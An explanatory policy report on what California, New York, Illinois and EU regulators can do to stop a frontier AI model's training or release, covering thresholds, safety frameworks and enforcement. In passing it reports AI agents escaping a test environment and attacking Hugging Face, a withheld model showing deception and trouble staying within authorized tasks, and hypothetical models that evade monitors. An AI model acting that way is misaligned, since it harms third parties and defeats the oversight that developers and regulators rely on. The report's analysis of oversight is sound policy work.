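# What regulators can do to stop a frontier AI model's training or release

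## The decisions at stake and the laws that touch them

Frontier AI regulation is the body of law that governs companies developing the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators have justified it mainly by pointing to possible harms that are rare but very large, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. California enacted the first such law in the United States in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since enacted closely related laws. The European Union regulates the same companies through its AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence with a separate chapter for general-purpose models.

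All of these laws require developers to write things down and report them. They differ much more in what an authority can do if it concludes that a company should not train or sell a particular model. The authority's options depend on which decision the company is about to make and what kind of power the authority has over it.

### Four decisions

A developer makes a model by running a very large computation over text and other data. This training run adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Preventing the run from starting is the only intervention that leaves no weights to steal or leak. But this is also when a regulator knows least about the model, because nobody can test it yet. The case against a run has to rest on its planned size and on how smaller predecessors behaved.

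Once training has produced a usable model, the company can use it extensively in its own work, before or without a public release. This is called internal deployment. The model might write the company's code or run experiments to help develop the next model, and customers and outside researchers may not know about it for months. The state statutes do not call this deployment. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when access is mainly for development or evaluation. The law addresses internal use separately, in duties about models that the developer uses "extensively internally".

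A developer can release a model to the public through an app, through paid access over the internet, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. The finished model can now be tested, so the evidence is better than at any earlier stage, but there may be very little time to act on it. California and New York require the developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the release, so a regulator who relies on that report may not get it until launch day.

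Keeping a released model available is also a decision. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off or limit it to certain customers. If the developer has published the weights, other people hold copies, and an order to the developer does not remove them. An authority that waits until after release can therefore count on such an order to withdraw the model only if the weights have not been published.

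The boundaries between these stages differ from law to law. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which builds its general capabilities, and includes everything the same company later does to the model, before or after launch. The company must assess and reduce serious risks throughout. California and New York, by contrast, require a separate transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a released model.

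### Five kinds of power

Prior approval is the strongest power a regulator can have. The company may not act until the regulator permits it, so the company has to produce the evidence, and any delay by the regulator holds the company back. In the United States, for example, a manufacturer cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it. None of the frontier AI laws contains such a rule. New York's comes closest in form, because a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But this requirement is much more like business registration than licensing. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, and the law does not let the regulator reject it on the ground that the model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

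A legislature can instead forbid an act outright and let a court enforce the ban by injunction, an order to do or not do something. The company doesn't need permission to act, so the authority has to notice the problem, bring a case and persuade a judge. In urgent cases, a judge can issue a temporary order before the full hearing. Defying either order is contempt of court. The first version of New York's law banned releases that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the kind of ban an injunction could enforce, but the legislature removed it in 2026. SB 53 provides for injunctions only where an employee complains of retaliation.

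An order to restrict or withdraw a product comes directly from the regulator, which doesn't have to win a lawsuit first. Regulators of ordinary products use such orders to pull faulty goods from shops. Among the laws compared here, only the EU AI Act provides for them, in Article 93, and they apply to a model's availability on the European market.

A penalty imposed afterwards can only deter a training run or release, by changing what the company expects to pay for going ahead. It also applies only if the company has broken a rule. Where the law has no rule against releasing a dangerous model, a developer who files every document, tells the truth and follows its own published safety framework can release one without committing any violation.

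The remaining power is compulsory disclosure, on which the American statutes mostly rely. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), defends this choice as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. He has a point, since a rule about specific capabilities written in 2024 would look odd today. Disclosure also gives others, such as whistleblowers, customers and prosecutors, something to act on. But it can help stop a model only if the information reaches someone who holds one of the other powers before the decision is made.

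### The statutes and the authorities behind them

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the risks that large developers find in their internal use of models. Cal OES may pass an incident report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency, but the act gives it no power to order a developer to respond to the incident. Only the Attorney General can sue for the act's civil penalties.

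New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS) will administer it, and the Attorney General can sue for penalties.

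The DFS office can also write rules. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a law firm's comparison of the two acts, notes that California gave its agency no similar authority. The scope of this power is uncertain, but the clause in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* mentions additional reporting and publication requirements, such as sending safety frameworks to the office. The office may well use the power to demand more information, but probably could not use it to restore a release ban that the legislature had just deleted.

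Providers of general-purpose models have had to comply with the chapter on such models in the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2025, except that models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. The Commission has had the power to enforce the chapter since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, impose fines, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. It exercises these powers through its AI Office and does not share them with national authorities.

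So far the AI Office has mostly talked to companies. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the Commission's first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Most of the relevant providers have signed the voluntary Code of Practice, which they can use to show that they meet the act. A regulator that talks to a company every few weeks may learn of a problem early, but it may also be slow to issue an order.

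Illinois joined the American group on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Its main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, which large developers must hire from 1 January 2028 to check their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as where Illinois goes further than the other two states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it. The duty to have a safety framework also starts in 2028, while a disclosure statement like New York's is due from 1 January 2027. The state's emergency management agency receives the reports, and the Attorney General enforces the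 act. The auditor examines whether the company has followed the statute, not whether its next model is safe to release, and an unfavorable audit does not suspend anything. Still, the act extends the states' shared approach to more of the market. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

### Which models and which companies

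All three state laws classify developers by the same compute and revenue thresholds. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, and a frontier developer is anyone who has trained one or started to. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

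The state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading human control.

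The EU sets a lower compute threshold and no revenue threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which makes it a systemic-risk model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

A company can estimate its position before it switches anything on. For the usual kind of large language model, the Commission's guidelines give the approximation

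C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters in the model and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six has a simple origin. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working backward to find out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

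Suppose a lab plans a model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of data:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

This is twelve times the EU line and 20% above the state line. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, and an error of that size would put the true figure anywhere from 0.84 × 10^26 to 1.56 × 10^26. That whole range is above the EU line, so the lab is a systemic-risk case in Europe, but a good-faith estimate could fall on either side of California's 10^26. Later work on the model will tend to push the total over the state line, because the state definitions count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications along with the original run. The EU count is broader still in that it includes the computation a company uses to generate its own private training data, even for samples it discards.

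The same guidelines offer a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilization. It can also be used to estimate how long a training run would take, and so how long a regulator would have to act. If 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips ran on average at half the guidelines' peak figure of 989 trillion operations per second each, the planned run would last about 56 days. An authority that learned of the run on its first day would have about eight weeks to investigate and act before the weights were complete. It would have less time if the company used more or newer chips.

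### A lab with a large run and little revenue

Suppose the company planning this run is a young, founder-controlled lab that is funded entirely by venture capital and has sold almost nothing. The run would take about 67 million chip-hours, which would cost about $135 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Investors could cover that even if the lab had no customers.

The lab becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training, since the state definitions include a person who has begun a run and intends to pass 10^26 operations. It is not a large frontier developer, because money that investors pay for shares is not revenue. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so even a very successful launch in March would not change the lab's status until the following January. The test also counts the revenue of "affiliates", which include any business under common control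 with the lab. If the founder also controlled a company with $600 million in sales, the lab would be large from the outset. This example assumes that there is no such company and that no investor has control.

The lab then owes California and New York the following.

| Duty | The example lab | A large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a model at release | Yes | Yes |
| Include summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | No | Yes |
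| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Send regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from retaliating against safety staff who report dangers (California) | Yes | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel (California) | No | Yes |
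| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs (New York) | No | Yes |

The exemptions affect the earlier decisions, about training and internal use. A large developer must explain how it reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company, and must keep Cal OES informed of its findings. But the example lab could train its model and use it internally for a year without reporting anything to either state, provided that no critical safety incident occurred. At release, it would publish details such as the model's supported languages and intended uses.

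Even the duties that do bind the lab are hard to enforce, because both acts reserve their civil penalties for large frontier developers. If the lab launched its model without a transparency report, it would break the law, but the penalty clause would not apply. Retaliation against an employee is an exception, because California lets the employee sue. Both acts also preserve remedies under other laws, which a prosecutor might be able to use instead.

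California's legislature made this choice knowingly. In SB 53's findings, it said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and it acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The example lab does not fit that reasoning well, because it is small by revenue but not behind the frontier as the statute uses the term. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the act's definitions, with the aim that "large frontier developer" should cover "well-resourced" developers. A lab that can spend $135 million on one computation is well resourced by most standards. But the department can only recommend, and the legislature would have to change the revenue threshold.

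RAISE applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A lab that trained and used its model entirely in California would not be covered until someone deployed or operated the model in New York. SB 53 has no express territorial limit, but Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state law does not apply to conduct outside California.

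The European rules would treat the lab differently because they apply to the model, regardless of the company's sales. The AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's capabilities and its effects on the Union market, public health, safety and fundamental rights. A company with no income can build a model as capable as a rich company's, so a revenue threshold would exempt some of the models the rules are meant to cover.

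The EU's duties apply, regardless of revenue, to any provider that supplies a model for distribution or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays for the model and wherever the company has its seat. If the lab intends to offer its model to Europeans, it should estimate the training computation before the large run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross 10^25 floating-point operations. The lab may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Safeguards it plans to add do not count as a reason for an exception.

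It is less clear whether the lab must notify the Commission of a training run if it has no plans for Europe. The AI Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The guidelines address companies that are training a model "with a view to placing it on the market". A lab planning to keep its model in-house, or to sell it only to Americans, could plausibly argue that it doesn't have to notify the Commission. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. If the lab's argument is right and it later decided to offer the model to European customers, the Commission might first hear of the model long after training had finished.

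## Published safety frameworks as enforceable promises

Neither California nor New York forbids a company to release a dangerous model, but a company can write such a ban into its own safety framework. California's SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and to follow it. The major developers were already publishing these documents voluntarily, as the legislature acknowledged in the bill. Since 1 January 2026, a large frontier developer that departs from its framework has violated state law.

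### What the states require

SB 53, as archived by AGORA, lists ten topics that a developer's framework must cover. Three of them cover the steps from testing a model to releasing it. The developer must describe the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses whether a model has reached one. It must describe the mitigations it applies in response, which might be filters that block requests about pathogens or tighter security around the weights. It must also describe how it reviews the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.

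A separate topic covers the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The other six topics are recognized standards, outside assessors, security for unreleased weights, incident response, internal governance and the procedure for updating the framework.

SB 53 only requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each of ten topics. The law prescribes no threshold, test or safeguard, and a framework could cover all ten topics without committing the company to withhold any model. The topics don't include the decision to start a training run.

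Once the company has made a commitment, though, the law is fairly strict about it. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million when a large developer fails to comply with its own framework. SB 53 separately forbids misleading statements about compliance, but excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The duty to comply has no such exception, so a company that honestly misreads its own framework may still break the law, although a court might treat the violation as less severe and set a lower penalty.

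New York's amended RAISE Act copies the ten topics and the duty to comply, except that the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). New York's Attorney General can seek penalties for publishing a document that doesn't meet the act's requirements, so a vague framework that passes in California might be a violation in New York. The act is not yet in force, so no court has interpreted "in detail". The new DFS office could clarify it by regulation, but the law firm Davis Polk points out that the office would first have to give notice and take comments.

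### The European version

The EU AI Act obliges providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, whether or not they write a framework. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice sets out one way to do this. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were also expected to face less regulatory scrutiny and smaller fines.

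Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), adherence is not conclusive evidence that a provider has complied with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that breaching the Code does not automatically breach the act either, because providers may use other appropriate methods to comply. A signatory that ignored its own framework would lose its simplest proof of compliance, and the AI Office could then enforce the underlying duty.

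The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, as it announced it would in July 2025 (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). Meta refused to sign. Euronews (2025) reported that its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that go "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The act still binds Meta, so the refusal only changes how Meta must prove that it complies.

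A signatory's framework must contain criteria for deciding when a systemic risk is acceptable, including a set of risk tiers, and a broad description of the safeguards each tier would require. Before it puts a model on the market, the company identifies the model's systemic risks, analyzes them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The company commits to proceed only when it judges the risks acceptable. This commitment covers developing and using a model as well as selling it, so it applies earlier than anything on California's list.

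In the EU, a company writes its own criteria, but it has to justify them, keep its framework at the state of the art and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before launch, so a company that used all the time allowed would leave the office about a week to object. California's SB 53 doesn't give any state official the job of judging whether a company's thresholds are good enough.

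The European Commission may not have enough staff to do this well. When the Code came out in July 2025, the experts who chaired its drafting urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. Their statement appears with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

### From a written promise to a lawsuit

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the European Code. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels, unless it takes further measures that reduce the risk sufficiently.

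Suppose OpenAI finds that a new model can reliably hide its actions from the systems that monitor it. The safety staff conclude and record that no available safeguard reduces the risk to an acceptable level, but executives launch the model anyway. By launching, OpenAI fails to comply with its own framework, which violates SB 53 even if the model never hurts anyone.

An honest transparency report, due by the same day, would summarize the finding and give the Attorney General most of the evidence needed to prove the violation. If the report were misleading, that would be a second violation, and a safety employee could take the original finding to the Attorney General with legal protection against retaliation. The Attorney General could then sue, prove that the company made the finding before launch, and ask the court for a penalty.

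SB 53 is enforced after a release. It doesn't let the Attorney General ask a judge beforehand to make a company keep the promises in its published safety framework, though a broken promise may also be deceptive under unfair-practices law, which allows injunctions. The promises probably have more effect inside the company, before the launch. A safety team that objects can get the company's lawyers to confirm that going ahead would be illegal, and the directors then have to decide whether to break the law knowingly. When frameworks were purely voluntary, the team could usually warn only of bad publicity.

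### Where the promise gives way

The example assumes that the staff concluded the risk was unacceptable, and the company controls that conclusion. OpenAI's framework sorts models into three tiers for each of three dangers: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It does not specify which tier is too dangerous to release, or which safeguards each tier requires. The top tier for loss of control describes a model that outperforms the most expert humans at most complex projects and can evade human control without monitors reliably detecting it. A model could be quite dangerous before reaching that tier. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and it hasn't yet defined any for harmful manipulation, the fourth danger in the document.

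OpenAI also decides whether a model has reached a tier. Under the framework, some tests can help to rule a tier out, but a high score doesn't establish that the model has reached it. The decision also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This discretion is reasonable because individual tests can be badly designed and a model may be more capable in use than in the laboratory. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. But the same discretion would let less careful managers explain away a worrying result. The Attorney General would then have to prove that the company didn't believe its own assessment, or that the assessment was too poor to count as following the framework.

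Outsiders might not see the relevant threshold, because SB 53 allows a company to redact its published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

The company can also change the promise. Both states require a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. When it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The company doesn't need anyone's approval or have to wait before applying the change, and the justification doesn't have to meet any standard. A company could relax a threshold on 1 March, release a model under the new threshold on 2 March and publish the change on 31 March, 29 days after the release.

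A prosecutor could answer that the published framework continues to bind the company until the new one replaces it. That reading fits the law's purpose of transparency, but it is not explicit in the statute. Under OpenAI's own procedure, its legal department oversees updates. Material updates also go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and OpenAI promises to publish them within the same 30 days.

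The Code of Practice is stricter. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the text changed, and signatories must send the AI Office the unredacted update within five business days of confirming it. They must also reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. Each assessment must include every time they failed to follow the framework since the last assessment. A company that weakened its framework just before a launch would therefore have to explain the change to a regulator within about a week, and show that the weaker text was still state of the art.

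### The breaches alleged so far

The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect, and it depended on an unclear sentence. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the company's first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the document it then used to classify dangerous capabilities. According to the Midas Project, that rating required OpenAI to add safeguards against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages safety research, and OpenAI launched without them.

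OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

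This was a fairly good test of the law, and it showed how much a company can gain from unclear drafting. OpenAI wrote the unclear sentence and published its own interpretation on the day it needed one. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI then published the Frontier Governance Framework in May and designated it as its SB 53 framework. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider safety practices, which it says go beyond current legal requirements. If OpenAI broke a promise found only in the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that SB 53 doesn't apply. That argument might fail, because the statute defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and both documents arguably fit that definition.

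The Midas Project's second complaint, in September, concerned the new framework and alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times during the year. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework, but that document doesn't cover loss of control. Astra received the framework's highest cyber rating. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied.

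OpenAI may have a defense, because in its framework it promised to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". The stronger claim may be about the transparency reports. SB 53 requires these reports to summarize the assessments a company carried out under its framework, so OpenAI either left those summaries out or didn't carry out the assessments. Neither complaint appears to have led to a penalty under SB 53.

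California did act after a more serious event. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November, as his office announced in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

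The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" when it tested the models. This is the state's first big case about a frontier developer's allegedly broken safety promises, but the complaint's caption cites the state's much older unfair competition and nuisance laws instead of SB 53, the framework statute. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

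### Two stops that no authority ordered

Companies sometimes hold a model back. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The problems reportedly included deception and difficulty staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

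The company tested a model, found the result unacceptable and did not deploy it, which closely resembles the sequence in OpenAI's framework. California was already investigating OpenAI at the time, and the prospect of defending another release may have made it easier for the company to be cautious. There is no public evidence that this influenced the decision, or that SB 53 required it. If management had judged the same results acceptable, an outsider would have had little basis for proving a breach.

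Anthropic's decision came at an earlier stage. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Neither state's law would have required the delay, since neither requires frameworks to cover the start of training, and neither prevents Anthropic from reversing it. The company can withdraw an announcement more easily than a framework commitment, for which it would at least have to publish a justification.

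The delay may also have been too short to matter much. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The two episodes are good evidence that companies can stop when they want to, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a company wants to continue.

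### Who should set the thresholds

The best-developed defense of the California design is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report. It starts from an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that an early rule may entrench the wrong policy, but waiting for good evidence may leave the public unprotected. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so legislators trust them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators use the findings to write better rules.

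Some contributors have since moved to organizations with a stake in the subject. One co-author now works at Anthropic and another at Cal OES, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. This doesn't make the argument wrong. The report calls for a stronger system of independent evaluation and better information about serious incidents, and it acknowledges that more should follow SB 53. Verification is currently the weaker half of the design because Cal OES receives summaries from companies but has no power under SB 53 to test a model itself.

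Critics object that the companies are writing their own law. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". Two companies with equally dangerous models could face different legal limits because one had promised more. That company would also carry more legal risk, which gives every developer a reason to keep its commitments few and vague. OpenAI keeps its legally required framework separate from its more ambitious one, which is consistent with that incentive but doesn't prove it was the motive.

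OpenAI supports part of the critics' case. Its blueprint for a federal framework argues that decisions about managing frontier risks should be made by representative government, "not by private companies acting alone". But in a commentary on the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology objects that its main requirements rely on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that do not yet exist. A state agency that had to set a numerical threshold for loss of control today would probably have to borrow one from the companies.

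This is a real obstacle to safety standards set by the state, but it doesn't justify every weakness in the current design. Even without a better science of evaluation, a legislature could require a company that weakens its framework to publish the new version several weeks before relying on it. The company would still set its own thresholds, but the Attorney General, customers and the company's own staff would have time to object before the release. Neither California nor New York has such a rule.

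## What authorities can see before a model is released

A regulator can object only to a training run or launch it knows about. The European Commission should hear of a large model months before its release, while California and New York may first hear of it when the public does. None of them can make a developer wait solely because officials haven't finished their review.

### Planning and training

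The earliest document is a notice under Article 52 of the EU AI Act. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold of 10^25 operations or it becomes known that the model will meet it. A company has to reserve chips and choose a model's size well in advance, so it will usually know before the run begins that the model will meet the threshold.

The 56-day run in the earlier example totals 1.2 × 10^26 operations and would pass the 10^25 threshold on its fifth day. A company that waited until then and used its full two weeks would notify the Commission on about day 19, with a third of the run complete. But a company planning a run twelve times the threshold can hardly deny knowing in advance that it will pass it. If it approved the run a month before training began, the notice would be due about two weeks before the start.

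The act does not define how firm a plan must be before it counts as knowledge. A company might argue that it was not certain until the run started, which would move the deadline to day 14 of the run, a quarter of the way through. The European Commission says providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so it evidently expects notification during development.

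The company has to show in its notice that the model meets or will meet the threshold. If training hasn't begun, it does this mostly by calculation, since there is no model to test. The Commission can start asking questions when the notice arrives, but the company doesn't need a reply before it starts or continues training.

California has no equivalent. A developer doesn't have to tell the state that it has started a run, however large.

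New York will at least know which large companies develop frontier models, because the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that amended the RAISE Act, requires them to file a disclosure statement with DFS. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the preceding five years. A developer that is publicly traded, or whose ultimate parent is, lists only holders of 50% or more, so its list may well be empty. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model is transferred or the information changes materially.

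The ownership list could help DFS find affiliates whose revenue would make a developer large. But only companies that already accept that they are large will file one, so DFS would get no list from a lab that wrongly considers itself small.

The statement also describes the company rather than its models, so a developer that files in December 2026 could begin several training runs in 2027 without updating anything. DFS might be able to ask companies to declare planned runs above a certain size, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the office can also write rules on additional reporting. A developer might object that the legislature meant the statement to cover only corporate details, and no court has ruled on the question.

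DFS opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) that the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) runs the portal. Governor Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire on 21 September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

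A large developer doesn't have to wait for DFS to review its disclosure statement after filing it. A company that never files may risk more than the $1,000 daily penalty. Chip Dispatch reported possible fines of $1 million, the maximum for a first violation under the act's general penalty clause. That clause covers a failure to "publish or transmit" a required document, and the Attorney General could argue that this includes a missing disclosure statement.

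### Internal use

The states learn about unreleased models mainly from a summary that large developers send every three months. The summary covers any assessments the developers have made of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. It goes to Cal OES in California and will go to DFS in New York.

The summary can arrive long after the use began. A company that finishes its assessment just after sending one summary can start using the model the next day and report the assessment three months later. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) also lets the developer specify another "reasonable schedule" and inform Cal OES in writing. In New York, DFS has to agree to the schedule, which gives the office some control over how old its information is. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, a guide to the amended act by the law firm DWT,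 advises large developers to consider negotiating for less frequent summaries.

Neither statute specifies what a summary must contain. A company could send a page of conclusions without the supporting test results, and neither statute expressly requires it to name the model. A company that has not assessed a risk has nothing to summarize, though it might be violating its own safety framework.

The two states also differ in who may read the summaries. Cal OES must limit access to staff with "a specific need to know", and the public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request. The clause that lets Cal OES forward incident reports to other agencies doesn't mention internal-use summaries. So if Cal OES learns of a dangerous internal model, it may have no clear authority to tell the Attorney General, who enforces the act. Cal OES could argue that the Attorney General's lawyers need to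 know, but the legislature would have done better to write that authority into the act.

New York did so. Its Department of Financial Services (DFS) may pass the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. According to EconoTimes, the Attorney General has had a dedicated AI enforcement unit to receive them since November 2026.

Neither agency can suspend the internal use while it reads. SB 53 also does not require Cal OES to review the summaries. It does require the office to review reports of critical safety incidents, which developers must file separately and on a much shorter deadline.

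### What the Commission can ask for

Before a launch, the AI Office has three ways to find out more than companies choose to put in a summary. It prefers to start with the least formal.

Since 2025, the European Commission's AI Office has held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with the providers of the most advanced models. Companies give the office information and discuss with it how they assess and reduce systemic risks, and whether this satisfies the AI Act. The Commission planned to continue, and perhaps intensify, these talks after its enforcement powers began in August 2026. In a dialogue, the office can ask about a model that is still in training, and the company can change its plans without admitting that it broke the law.

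A company can launch a model during a dialogue with the office. But the office can now follow an evasive answer with a formal demand, which probably makes these dialogues more useful than they were in their first year. A company that expects to need the office's goodwill might also voluntarily delay a European launch for a few weeks to settle a concern.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office require a provider to hand over documents and information. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists technical documentation, summaries of training data and model reports as examples. The office could use this power to get the full test results behind a company's claim that a model is safe. A provider that refuses, or that supplies incomplete or misleading information, can be fined. Providers do not have to delay training or release while officials review the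 material.

Formal requests also take time to answer. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in its WSGR Data Advisor, advises companies to prepare procedures for answering them that include legal review and accuracy checks. These precautions are sensible because an inaccurate answer can itself lead to a fine, but they mean that a request sent two weeks before launch might not produce much in time.

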